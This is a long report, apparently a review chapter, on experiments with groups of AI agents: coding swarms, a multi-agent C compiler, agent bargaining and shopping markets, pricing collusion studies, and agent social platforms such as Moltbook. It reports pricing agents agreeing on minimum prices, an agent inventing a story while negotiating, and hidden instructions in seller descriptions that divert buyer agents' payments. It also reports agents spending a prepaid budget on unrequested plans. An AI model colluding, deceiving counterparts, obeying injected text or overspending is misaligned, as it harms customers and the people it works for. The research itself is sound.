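Field records rarely show many agents working on one project at the same time, so Anthropic's staged game-building trial is more useful here. Swarms of 10 to 80 agents worked on a fantasy game for twelve hours. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and each swarm shared a discussion forum and a repository. Anthropic tested Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview.

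It also tried three prompts. One told the agents to form teams and work together, another specified which teams to form, and the third made one agent chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it. The prompt made little difference. All the games were bad. They had baffling interfaces, were hard to learn, and ran at unplayable speeds.

Anthropic tracked two measures of coordination. The merge fraction is the proportion of pull requests that agents had merged by the end of the twelve hours. Code sharing measures how much an agent works in files that other agents also write. It averages the proportion of each of the agent's files that others wrote, giving more weight to files where the agent wrote more.

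For example, suppose an agent wrote 90 of the 100 lines in the file for the game's map and 10 of the 100 lines in the file for combat, and other agents wrote the rest. The weights are 0.9 and 0.1, and the other agents' shares of the two files are 0.1 and 0.9, so the score is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. The score is low because most of the agent's work is in a file that it mostly wrote itself. If it had written only 10 lines in each file, it would score 0.9, and if it had worked only in files that no other agent edited, it would score 0.

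The older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, worked in the same files but coordinated poorly. With 80 agents, they opened 876 and 980 pull requests respectively, about one per agent per hour, but merged few of them. The pull requests often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. For both models, the fraction of pull requests they merged fell steeply as the swarm grew from 10 agents to 80.

Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of the pull requests they opened, but their median agent wrote nearly all the code in its own files. This almost guarantees a high merge fraction, because pull requests that never alter the same lines cannot produce a textual conflict. The merged code may still not work together. For example, one agent may write combat code in which a player's health runs from 0 to 100, while another writes a potion that adds 0.2. Only Sonnet 5, the newest of the five models,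 combined relatively high code sharing with a high merge fraction.

Dividing a program into files with clear owners is ordinary good practice, though Anthropic describes the agents that kept to their own files as hardly working together at all. A 2011 study by Bird and colleagues, cited by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, found that the number of minor contributors to a component of Windows predicted its failures better than its size or complexity did. A low sharing score could therefore reflect either a sensible division of labour or a failure to communicate. A playable game would have been evidence of a sensible division, but no model produced one. Sonnet 5's game was also poor, so neither measure is much of a guide to the quality of the software.

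### Forty-five agents searching for flaws

Some tasks hardly require agents to fit their results together. In another staged trial, Anthropic gave 45 agents the same instruction, to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents could coordinate on a shared forum and were asked to review each other's findings. A separate arbiter agent decided whether each reported flaw was new and valid. One agent overlooking a flaw doesn't invalidate what another has found, whereas a mistake in a game's shared code can break everyone's work.

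With Mythos Preview, the swarm found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Anthropic also ran agents on the same model that each had an assigned section of code and could not communicate with each other. They found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens. The swarm therefore used about 100,000 tokens per flaw and the independent agents about 310,000, so coordination appears to have tripled the number of flaws found per token.

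However, the swarm could search anywhere, while the independent agents had to concentrate on each project's core directories. Roughly half of the flaws the swarm found were outside those directories. Counting only the flaws inside them, about 133, the swarm used around 200,000 tokens per flaw, and Anthropic considers the two methods comparable on this basis. The remaining gap is hard to interpret because "roughly half" is imprecise and the calculation includes all the swarm's tokens, even those used outside the core directories. Excluding those tokens would lower the swarm's figure, but Anthropic does not say how many there were.

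Much of the swarm's apparent advantage may therefore have come from its freedom to search where flaws were easier to find, which independent agents could also be given. A better comparison would let independent agents choose where to search and give them the same number of tokens as the swarm. Anthropic observed agents in the swarm building tools and specialising in particular kinds of search, and it expects such coordination to outperform independent work in future, but this trial does not yet show that advantage.

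The swarm and the independent agents had only 12 findings in common. The swarm missed 9 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found, despite using four times as many tokens. Someone who wants to find as many flaws as possible therefore has reason to use both methods. The choice of model also mattered a great deal, as a coordinating swarm running on Opus 4.8 found 41 flaws.

### Sixteen agents and a compiler

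The most successful of Anthropic's shared projects was a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published in February 2026 by Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini, describes how 16 agents running on Opus 4.6 wrote one for C. This was also a staged trial. The agents produced about 100,000 lines of code over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000.

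The agents had no leader and no way to send each other messages. They divided the work with locks, which were small text files in a shared folder. To claim the work on "if" statements, for example, an agent created a file named after that task. If two agents tried to claim the same task, Git's handling of the clash forced the second to pick another. After finishing a task, an agent merged the others' latest changes, resolved any conflicts, uploaded its own work and deleted the lock. Conflicts were frequent, but the agents usually resolved them.

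This kind of lock works only if both agents give the task the same name. Copies of one model probably choose matching names more often than people would, since many agents in an early version of the game trial chose identical branch names.

Locks also work only when the work can be divided into separate tasks. While the compiler was failing hundreds of different tests, each agent could choose one failure and fix it. Then the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, which is a single large program that either works or doesn't. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' fixes, so sixteen agents achieved no more than one would have.

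Carlini solved this with GCC, an established compiler that the agents could treat as correct. A new test compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest, chosen at random, with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel failed, the fault had to involve the randomly chosen files, and further rounds narrowed it down. Because the selections differed, the agents found different bugs and could work in parallel again. Some bugs appeared only when two particular files were compiled together, and finding these required an additional search for pairs.

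Two problems that occur in ordinary repositories also appeared here. The agents often reimplemented existing functions, so Carlini assigned one agent to merge duplicates. Near the end, new features frequently broke old ones, so he added automatic tests that new changes had to pass.

The finished compiler could build a working Linux kernel for three types of processor, though it needed GCC for one start-up step on x86, and it passed 99 per cent of most test suites. But its programs ran less efficiently than GCC's do with all optimisation switched off, and late bug fixes kept breaking other features. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Willison reports an outside assessment by Chris Lattner, who created the Swift programming language and the LLVM compiler tools. Lattner was generally impressed and compared the result to a "competent textbook implementation".

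Opus 4.6, the model used to build this compiler, was also one of the two models that left most of their pull requests unmerged in the game trial. Differences in set-up probably explain the different results. Agents writing a C compiler can check their work against existing test suites and another, correct compiler, but they can't test whether a fantasy game is fun. The compiler's agents also uploaded their work directly, without pull requests, and all sixteen had the same goal, unlike the three agents that Anthropic told to rewrite one server in different languages. But the project also had fewer agents than the largest game swarms, and they had two weeks instead of twelve hours. Carlini did not run the project without locks or with weaker tests for comparison, so it is unclear how much each of these differences contributed.

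## Agents buying, selling and setting prices

The sixteen agents that built a C compiler shared a goal, but a buyer's agent and a seller's agent have conflicting ones, because each dollar the buyer saves is a dollar less for the seller. They can bargain by exchanging messages until they agree on a price or give up. Sellers' agents also affect each other through the prices they post. Few real purchases so far seem to have an agent on both sides, so the evidence consists of one staged trial with real goods and a larger number of simulations.

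### A classified market for 69 employees

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes the staged trial. In December 2025, the company recruited 69 employees at its San Francisco office. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Each employee's answers went into their agent's instructions. Everyone had a $100 budget, which Anthropic later paid out as a gift card, adjusted for what their agent had bought and sold.

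The agents traded in a channel on Slack, the office's messaging service. A program went through them in random order and let each one list an item, make an offer or close a deal. Nobody could correct an agent or veto a purchase once trading had begun. One employee had asked for an agent that talked like a cowboy down on his luck, and it tried to buy a bicycle. Another agent asked $75 for a ten-year-old folding bike that needed repairs, the cowboy agent offered $55, and they agreed on $65.

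Anthropic ran four such markets in parallel with the same people and goods. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Participants did not know how the markets differed or which one would count until they had finished a survey about the results.

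The employees met to exchange goods based on the deals from only one of the all-Opus markets. The agents in that market made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000, from more than 500 listed items. In the survey, 46 per cent said they would pay for such a service. However, the short interviews had given the agents little information. One employee received a snowboard identical to the one he already owned, and an agent arranging a day out with a dog made up a story about moving into a new home.

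### What the stronger model gained

The two mixed markets allow a comparison between the models, although nobody carried out the deals made there. The p-value in the table is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect.

| Opus compared with Haiku | Estimated difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
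| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price of the same item, as seller | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price of the same item, as buyer | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, on a scale of 1 to 7 | 0.22 higher | 0.378 |

The average item sold for $20.05, so an Opus seller gained about 13 per cent of the average price. Some differences were much larger. The folding bike sold to the same buyer for $38 instead of $65 when Haiku represented its owner.

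Opus sellers received an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. The $5.55 gap is more than twice the $2.45 difference estimated for the same item, so part of it probably reflects which items changed hands. The estimates for the same item could also be too high because, as Anthropic points out, the completed deals were not random, and Opus agents may have been better at finding good opportunities.

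The people represented by Haiku did not seem to notice their disadvantage. On a scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), participants gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. An average near the midpoint of 4 can also result from deals that were unfair in opposite directions, so how people ranked their complete results is a better test. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's.

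With only 28 people, a real preference of 60 to 40 would usually go undetected, so this is weak evidence that people cannot tell the difference. But participants saw the results of all four markets side by side. A customer in a real market sees only the deal their own agent made, so they would find it harder to know what a better agent could have achieved.

Telling an agent to bargain hard did not make up for a weaker model. Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics received about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After adjusting for asking price, the difference was about $1 and not statistically significant. Buyers who asked for aggressive tactics did not pay less. Anthropic notes that these results are somewhat in tension with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, which found that people's prompting strategies affect how well their agents perform.

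Stronger models also do better in simulations with invented goods. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), models with more parameters got larger discounts as buyers and higher profits as sellers, and the seller's model affected the outcome more than the buyer's. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), 12 of 13 models did better as sellers than as buyers on the deals they closed, although they closed slightly fewer as sellers. Project Deal found that a stronger model brought about the same benefit on both sides, so any advantage to sellers may depend on how a simulation sets up the sale.

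Training for the task can matter as well as general ability. In an example from *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), a seller's agent faced three buyers who all opened with bids between $9.00 and $10.50, whatever their budgets. An untrained agent pursued the buyer who bid $10.50, whose budget was $25.40, and ignored the other two, one of whom had a budget of $40.11. An agent trained on such negotiations quoted all three buyers the list price of $34.99 and waited to see who would raise their bid. The buyer with the largest budget went from $10.45 to $18.00. These two transcripts illustrate how training can help, but not how often it decides a sale.

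### Choosing among offers

A buyer's agent often has to choose a seller as well as agree on a price. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) studied this choice in a simulation built at Microsoft. The larger version had 100 customer agents and 300 business agents, using invented data about Mexican restaurants or building contractors. Customer agents could search for businesses, message them, receive offers and pay.

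Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two amenities, such as parking. A purchase that met all of these requirements was worth twice the average price of the items, and any other purchase was worth nothing. For example, if a meal cost $12 on average, a customer who wanted parking and paid $10 for the meal gained $14 if the restaurant had parking and lost $10 if it didn't.

When the search returned the three businesses that best matched a request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash achieved close to the highest possible total gain for customers. With an ordinary keyword search, increasing the number of results from three to a hundred reduced customers' total gain by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses on the longer lists, but Gemini contacted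 all of them and did no better.

The agents also tended to accept whichever offer arrived first. Depending on the model and the type of business, they chose the first offer 60 to 100 per cent of the time and almost never chose the third. Bansal and colleagues report a 10- to 30-fold advantage for responding first, though the smallest gap they reported was 60 per cent against 13.3 per cent, or 4.5-fold. Taking the first offer is a worse choice when a better one arrives later, and the researchers suggest this as one explanation for the poor results with long lists. It does no harm when all the offers are equally good, and a related test of the order of search results used identical businesses.

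Some sellers in the simulation also lied. Fake awards and invented reviews increased payments to dishonest businesses when the buyer's agent ran on one of the weaker models, and hidden instructions in a business's description often diverted every payment. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tactics. The tested models date from 2025 or earlier, and neither buyers nor sellers could learn from previous purchases. Newer agents in a market with repeat customers may therefore behave differently.

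*PriceBench* (2026), a later test of agents that make bookings, requires a model to overcome the preference for the first offer. The test can measure how the model weighs price, quality and brand only if the order of the offers does not decide the model's choice.

This preference also affects how sellers compete. A restaurant gains little from cutting its prices if customers' agents have already paid a faster rival, so prices could stay high even if sellers don't coordinate. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov et al., 2026) cites work by Affonso on a related problem, in which platforms and sellers independently learn to exploit shopping agents' biases.

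### Why identical sellers undercut one another

Economists use the Bertrand game to study what happens when customers compare prices. Several sellers offer the same product and set their prices at the same time. Everyone buys from the cheapest seller, and sellers tied for the lowest price split the customers equally.

Suppose each unit costs a seller 10, customers will buy 100 units, and three sellers all charge 16. Together they make a profit of 600, or 200 each. A seller who drops to 15.99 gets every customer and earns 599. The other two now sell nothing, so they do better by cutting to 15.98. Even with only two sellers, undercutting continues until the price reaches 10 or a cent above it, where a further cut would bring no profit.

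If the game continues for many rounds, a seller also has to consider what rivals will do next. Suppose each seller charges 16 as long as all the others do, but charges 10 for ever after anyone undercuts. Let *w* be the weight that a seller puts on profit in the next round compared with the same profit now. If *w* is 0.9, for example, 100 next round is worth 90 today. Keeping the price at 16 is then worth

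200 + 200*w* + 200*w*² + … = 200 / (1 − *w*).

Undercutting brings in almost 600 once and nothing afterwards. Holding the price is worth about the same when 1 − *w* is one third, so each of the three sellers gains by holding it if *w* is at least 2/3. With eight sellers, each earns only 75 per round by holding the price, while an undercutter still takes almost 600, so the threshold rises to 7/8. In general, *n* sellers sharing a profit *P* earn *P*/*n* each per round. Holding the price is worthwhile if (*P*/*n*) / (1 − *w*) is at least *P*, that is, if *w* is at least 1 − 1/*n*.

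The condition assumes that rivals notice a price cut immediately. If they take two rounds to notice, the undercutter collects the full profit in both, and the threshold for three sellers rises from 0.67 to about 0.82. High prices are therefore easier to sustain when prices are public and updated often.

A firm that changes its prices every day should value tomorrow's profit almost as much as today's, so its *w* would be close to 1 unless it expects the market to disappear soon. Even eight sellers would easily meet the condition. But meeting it only means that high prices can last if every seller expects the others to cooperate. Charging 10 is also stable if every seller expects the others to do the same. Experiments are needed to find out which outcome a particular group of sellers will reach, because the theory of repeated games only identifies which outcomes are possible (Bichler, Hierhager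 and colleagues, 2026, *How language model agents reshape price competition*).

### Price floors by round three

Anthropic's simulated market was a Bertrand game with three to eight agents, each with a wholesale cost of 10 and the goal of maximising its own profit. When the agents could message each other privately, they began colluding almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by round 3. One agent wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) mentions a similar result from the company Andon Labs, whose agents colluded through the communication available to them.

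When Anthropic removed the private channel, the agents matched prices to the penny through the public listings board. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but matching alone does not establish it, because sellers who compete as hard as possible also end up with the same price, at or just above 10. A matched price of 16 would point to collusion, unlike one of 10.01, but Anthropic does not report the price. It also does not report the number of runs or the models, so it is unclear how reliably the agents behaved this way or whether eight sellers were as successful as three.

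### From GPT-4 to GPT-5.2

Fish and colleagues published the first version of their experiment in January 2024, and most later work has followed its design. Two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds and could not communicate. Each saw both sellers' prices for the previous 100 rounds, its own sales and profits, and the notes it had written to itself. Each had instructions to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of cooperation. The products differed slightly, so the cheaper seller attracted more customers but not all of them.

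With a cost of 1 per unit, the competitive price in this market was 1.47, and a monopolist owning both firms would have charged 1.92. The researchers ran the game 21 times with each of two prompts. One repeated an instruction not to undermine profitability, and the other mentioned that undercutting the competitor typically increases sales volume. Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level. Prices averaged 1.69 with the second prompt, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices. They were higher with the first prompt and sometimes exceeded the monopoly price.

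To find out why the agents' prices were high, Fish and colleagues restarted the games from earlier rounds and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent's next price rose by an average of about 0.04, compared with a monopoly markup of 0.92. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by about the same amount. The agents' written concern about price wars therefore affects what they charge, but it explains only a small part of the high prices.

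The agents also punished price cuts, though much more gently than the theory assumes. With the first prompt, a 10-cent cut by one seller was followed by a cut of about 1 cent by the other in the next round. A purely selfish seller could easily ignore such a small punishment, so high prices may persist partly because the agents rarely test whether undercutting would be profitable.

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the first prompt. The average price was 1.79 and the median 1.72, still well above the competitive level. This makes it unlikely that the original result was peculiar to an old model, although both models come from OpenAI and the market still had only two sellers.

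### When high prices fail to last

Later experiments changed the conditions, and in several of them high prices weakened or disappeared. All of them are simulations.

Bichler and colleagues returned to the stricter game with identical products. Agents that saw the full record of past prices and chose one price each round could keep prices well above cost. Other agents received a summary of past results and, once every 25 rounds, assigned a probability to each possible price. Software then drew the actual prices using those probabilities. When these agents played each other, prices fell towards cost. The same model can therefore produce either outcome, depending on the software around it.

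The researchers also tested older learning algorithms, most of which eventually reached competitive prices. Those that learned only from their own profits needed between 100,000 and 10 million rounds of training. At one price change a day, 100,000 rounds would take about 274 years. Language models don't need this training, which is one reason firms might prefer them. It also makes their behaviour in the first few hundred rounds more important.

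Most earlier experiments had used the same model for every seller. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) tested markets of four sellers, using cheap models from four companies with as little reasoning as each company's settings allowed. Lee mainly measured how much of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit the sellers captured. When all four sellers used the same model, Claude agents captured 79 per cent of the gap, Gemini agents 72 per cent and DeepSeek agents 24 per cent. GPT agents captured none of it because they raised prices above even the monopoly level and lost customers.

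Mixing models did not reliably lower prices. Markets that included Gemini tended to be more collusive than expected from markets where all sellers used the same model, and those that included Claude tended to be less collusive than expected. Only a market with one agent from each company was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. A shared model therefore makes matching easier in some cases but is not necessary for it.

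In mixed markets, the agents that raised prices did not earn the most. Gemini opened with the highest price, and its rivals priced a few cents below it and took more of the sales. Once the market had settled, Gemini responded to only about one in five new undercuts. DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Fish and colleagues also found that the agent with the lower price earned more when they paired agents using their two different prompts. All four models in the mixed markets were from the cheapest tier, and their profits differed because of how willing each was to lead or follow on price. In bargaining, by contrast, a weaker model tends to lose money to a stronger one.

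The number of sellers also matters, though experiments have found effects of different sizes. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) used agents based on DeepSeek-R1 that did not know how demand depended on price. They made agents "patient" or "short-sighted" by telling them to maximise profit over a longer or shorter period.

| Sellers | Average price above the competitive level |
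|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| Two patient agents, one with less data on rivals' prices | 7% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

The decline from three sellers to five and the effect of patience both fit the condition that *w* must be at least 1 − 1/*n*, but the rise from two sellers to three does not. Lee's four Claude agents captured most of the monopoly profit. The number of sellers at which high prices collapse probably depends on the model and the set-up.

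Agents' patience is also hard to control through instructions. When Fish and colleagues told their GPT-4 agents that earlier profit was always preferable to later profit, the average price only fell from 1.689 to 1.685. The instruction even made the agents write about price wars more often. Keppo and colleagues instead gave their agents specific time horizons, which may explain why their instructions worked.

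In all of these experiments, the group of sellers is fixed. In a real market, if eight shops charged 16 for something that costs 10, a ninth could enter at 14 and take their customers, unless it also learned to match their prices. The simulated customers are formulas that respond to prices in a regular way, whereas real customers can wait for a sale, stay loyal to a brand or ask for a discount. Real costs also change without rivals knowing, so a shop that sees a competitor cut its price may not know whether the competitor is undercutting it or has found a cheaper supplier.

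Some evidence from real markets comes from older pricing software that did not use language models. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, which found that in local markets with two competing stations, profit margins rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. This is consistent with the idea that algorithms can learn to keep prices high together. Keppo and colleagues consider language-model pricing too recent for a comparable field study, although airlines such as Delta have begun using generative AI to set some fares.

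### Matching without an agreement

Competition law generally prohibits agreements between competitors to fix prices. The private messages in Anthropic's market record an offer to coordinate and an agreed minimum price, which would be familiar evidence if two sales managers had written them. Agents that only watch a public board leave no such record. Each looks at its rivals' prices and chooses the most profitable response, as an honest shopkeeper does when matching a competitor's price. Bichler and colleagues describe their own results as prices above the competitive level rather than "algorithmic collusion", because "collusion" has a specific meaning in competition law.

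A high price is not proof either. Researchers can tell when a price is high in an experiment because they set the costs and demand themselves. An authority investigating a real market has to estimate both, and the firms can argue that their costs rose or that customers were willing to pay more.

Fish and colleagues show a conversation in which GPT-4 assures a merchant that it will not help form a cartel, although GPT-4 agents kept prices high in the paper's experiments. A merchant could seek this assurance in good faith, give the agent a harmless instruction to maximise profit, and still end up charging too much. Fish and colleagues quote the economist Klein, who warned in 2020 that such cases may be very difficult to prosecute because businesses may not know what strategy their algorithm has learned.

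However, authorities do not accept ignorance as a defence. Fish and colleagues also quote Daniel Glad, an official at the US Department of Justice, who said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance". He meant that a company needs to understand how its pricing technology works. To do that, a company would have to test the complete system against other sellers as well as read the instructions, because Bichler and colleagues found that the format of the price history and the frequency of decisions also affect the outcome.

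Telling agents not to collude is an easy precaution, but the evidence on whether it works is mixed. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini agents responded to such instructions. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested pairs of agents that chose how much to sell instead of what to charge. According to Lee, a prohibition in the prompt did not reduce collusion in those tests, but an external enforcement system did.

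Another approach is to restrict the data that sellers share. The US Department of Justice took this approach in its case against RealPage, which targeted information-sharing as a way for firms to coordinate. Keppo and colleagues' results support it, since prices fell from 22 to 7 per cent above the competitive level when one agent had less data about its rival. But Bichler and colleagues found that prices could stay above cost even when one of two agents could not see the other's prices. The agent that could see its rival's prices set a high price, and the other learned from its own profits how far below that price it could sell. Restricting public prices would also make it harder for customers to find the cheapest seller.

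## Agents on social platforms and in group chats

An agent on a social platform can ignore everything the others write, unlike a pricing agent, which has to respond to its rivals because their prices affect its profit. A busy forum may therefore contain little interaction.

Observers disagree about whether agents on these platforms are forming an early society, with its own communities, customs and influential members, or repeating people's instructions in enormous numbers. The two can look the same from outside. If a thousand agents write that they dread losing their memories, they may have picked up the subject from each other, or their instructions may all contain the same sentence about memory. Telling these apart requires knowing whether an agent would have written something else after reading different posts.

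### How Moltbook works

Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, an internet forum for AI agents, on 28 January 2026. It looks like Reddit, with threads in topic-based communities, but only agents are supposed to post, comment and vote. A person first sets up an agent, usually with the open-source program OpenClaw. The agent registers and receives a key, and its owner confirms ownership by posting a message on X. OpenClaw then activates the agent, typically every 30 minutes to four hours. Each time, the agent fetches the site's current instructions, reads some posts and decides whether to vote, comment or write a post.

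At first, Moltbook did not check whether an agent had written a post, so anyone with a key could send the same commands an agent would by hand. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that an exposed database also let people post as any agent. The site went offline for about 44 hours, until 3 February, and every agent then needed a new key. Later that month, Moltbook added a garbled arithmetic puzzle that language models solve faster than people. This check is weak because a person can use a script to send the puzzle to a model and then post whatever they want.

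Meta bought Moltbook on 10 March for an undisclosed sum, and the site is still active. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses an archive of 3.1 million posts up to 6 May. Even if 1.4 million of these date from the first three weeks, agents averaged more than 20,000 posts a day after that.

Published membership figures differ more than tenfold because they count different things.

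| What the figure counts | Date | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Registered accounts | 6 June | 2,895,874 |
| Accounts with a verified human owner | 6 June | 206,839 |
| Accounts in the archive of posts and comments | 27 January to 6 May | 179,062 |
| People behind the 1.5 million accounts then registered | early February | about 17,000 |

One person could register thousands of accounts on Moltbook with a simple script, and many of these accounts never posted. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, describe the platform as having about 2.6 million agents, but only 38,830 accounts in their data had written a post. The number of active accounts is the better measure here, since an account that never posts cannot influence anyone through its writing.

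### People behind the posts

In Moltbook's first days, agents discussed their own consciousness, founded a religion called Crustafarianism and published manifestos against humanity. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity". Li investigated whether people were behind these posts by examining when each account posted. OpenClaw wakes an agent on a schedule, but a person can tell the agent to post at any moment. Li measured how irregularly each account posted by dividing the standard deviation of the time between its posts by the average. An account that posts exactly every four hours scores 0. Li treated scores below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and scores above 1 as a sign of human influence.

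Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts in the first two weeks, 15.3 per cent scored below 0.5 and 54.8 per cent above 1. These percentages are less reliable than they look because the 44-hour outage can raise an account's score. An account that posted every four hours for three days before the outage and for a week after it would score about 1.09 if the calculation included the outage. It would then count as human-influenced, although its schedule never changed. The results also depend heavily on the period. In three-day windows, the share of accounts with regular timing ranged from 9.2 per cent just before the outage to 47.9 per cent just after it.

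The method can also make the opposite error, because an owner can write an advertisement and have an agent post it on schedule. Li uses the outage to validate the method, but the paper is inconsistent about whether human-operated or scheduled accounts came back first.

Li searched for the first post on each of six themes that had attracted attention, and none came from an account with clearly regular timing. Anti-human posts fell from 0.43 per cent of the total before the outage to 0.06 per cent after it. Another theme, agents writing about "my human", came from the site's own instructions, which suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with.

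People also produced much of the apparent conversation. Four accounts wrote 32 per cent of the comments in Li's data, nearly all of them on 5 February. When more than one of these accounts commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds, which suggests that a script was posting them.

The dispute is partly about what counts as human involvement. A person may write a post, tell an agent to write one, or give an agent a personality and a purpose weeks before it posts. In Science News' *Welcome to the weird world of AI agent teams*, cybersecurity researcher Michael Riegler says many agents had instructions to scam or hack others. Such an agent could follow its schedule perfectly and so look autonomous by Li's measure.

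### What an agent reads before it writes

*What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (Dube, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 361,605 posts and 2.8 million comments from 47,379 agents over 23 days. Science and technology accounted for 28 per cent of the substantive posts, and economics and finance for 23 per cent. About 21 per cent concerned the agents' own identity, abilities or experiences.

To explain this, the researchers inspected everything OpenClaw supplied to the model behind one agent, Corvus. The instructions, tool descriptions and files about the agent's identity came to about 25,300 tokens, so a typical post of 200 tokens made up less than 0.8 per cent of what the model received. One identity file includes the line "Each session you wake up fresh; these files are your memory". OpenClaw agents share the template for these files, so many agents could start writing about memory loss without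 having read each other's posts.

However, a post can strongly influence what an agent writes even if it makes up little of the text the agent reads, just as a ten-word question can determine a model's entire answer after thousands of words of instructions. Li also classified only 2.5 per cent of posts as following the site's suggested topics, so those suggestions do not directly account for most of the content. A better test would run the same agent with different posts, and then with the same posts but a different identity file. Dube and colleagues suggest such experiments, including shrinking the identity file, but have not run them.

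Agents rarely sustained a conversation. Dube and colleagues found that 94.7 per cent of comments replied to a post rather than to another comment. Their software classified nearly half of comments as mere acknowledgement, promotion or generic filler, though they did not check these labels against human judgement. In Li's data, agents returned a comment on their own posts about 1 per cent of the time, compared with 20 to 30 per cent in typical human networks.

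When a session ends, OpenClaw also discards what an agent has read unless the agent has written it into a memory file. A post can therefore influence an agent's immediate reply without affecting what it writes the next day.

### Whether contact changes an agent

Li, Li and Zhou looked for lasting effects in 290,251 posts and 1.8 million comments from Moltbook's launch to 8 February. They first tested whether agents learn from votes. They divided each agent's posts into batches (of ten, for example) and measured whether the next batch was closer in meaning to the posts that had scored well than to those that had scored badly. Shuffling the scores at random barely changed the results, so the votes seemed to have no effect.

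In a second test, the researchers checked whether agents become more like those they comment on. They compared an agent's posts from before and after a comment, for example 20 of each, with the post it had commented on and with a random post from the same day. The random post served as a control, because agents responding to the same news or instructions would also move closer to posts they had never commented on. On average, agents did not move towards the posts they had commented on, and the results largely matched those for random posts.

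The researchers also published 45 posts asking agents to recommend influential accounts or notable posts. Thirty received no comments, and only one received recommendations of accounts or posts that existed.

These tests are good evidence against strong, lasting influence, but they could miss weaker kinds. At one post every four hours, 20 posts take more than three days, so the average would hide an effect that lasted for one session. Only very active accounts wrote enough posts for the second test. Three accounts wrote about a quarter of all comments and could dominate the results if they qualified. The researchers also removed any post that appeared more than 1,000 times without variation, which excludes the most obvious cases of copying. *The Moltbook Files* (2026), another study of the platform, cites research that found agents did shift towards content that earned upvotes, so the effect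 of votes is not settled.

### Trust links between 626 agents

On the Pilot Protocol, a network for encrypted messages, two agents can communicate only after accepting each other. A registry records these trust links but not the messages. Calin (2026), in *Emergent Social Structures in Autonomous AI Agent Networks*, analysed a single snapshot of 626 agents from 11 February. It contained 1,567 links between different agents, and 412 agents belonged to one connected group. On average, 37 per cent of the possible pairs among an agent's contacts were linked to each other, compared with an expected figure of under 1 per cent in a random network of the same size and density.

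Calin interprets this as a society that nobody designed, formed mostly by agents that found and installed the software without human direction. But Calin works for Vulture Labs, the company that runs the network, and the data cannot confirm this account because they do not distinguish agents that joined by themselves from those that people set up.

A set-up script could produce several of the same patterns. The registry assigns addresses in order, and many links connect agents with neighbouring addresses. If a script registered agents one after another and linked each to the two before it, most agents would have four contacts, and three of the six possible pairs among those contacts would be linked. That is 50 per cent, which is more clustering than Calin found. A script that worked through a list of addresses could also explain why 64 per cent of the agents had a trust link to themselves,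 a possibility Calin mentions.

Knowing when the links formed and who owned each agent would help separate the two explanations. If agents with different owners formed links weeks after registration, and did so more often after useful exchanges, that would suggest they were choosing their contacts. Links that all appeared within seconds of registration would point to a script.

### Group chats that keep going

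Influence between agents is easier to see in a small group. In summer 2025, the journalist Evan Ratliff created several agents to run a technology start-up, according to Science News. When he asked about their weekend, one claimed to have gone hiking, and others added their own hiking stories. After Ratliff logged off, the agents kept planning a company wilderness outing until they had used up the $30 he had prepaid.

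A conversation can continue indefinitely if each message draws at least one reply on average. On Moltbook, Dube and colleagues found only about one reply to a comment for every 18 comments made directly on posts, so most exchanges ended quickly. The difference between Moltbook and group chats may have more to do with software than with how sociable the agents are. Moltbook's agents check the site occasionally and choose from a long list of posts, whereas group chat software may prompt an agent to answer every new message. Ratliff later limited the number of turns each agent could take.

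### The AI Village

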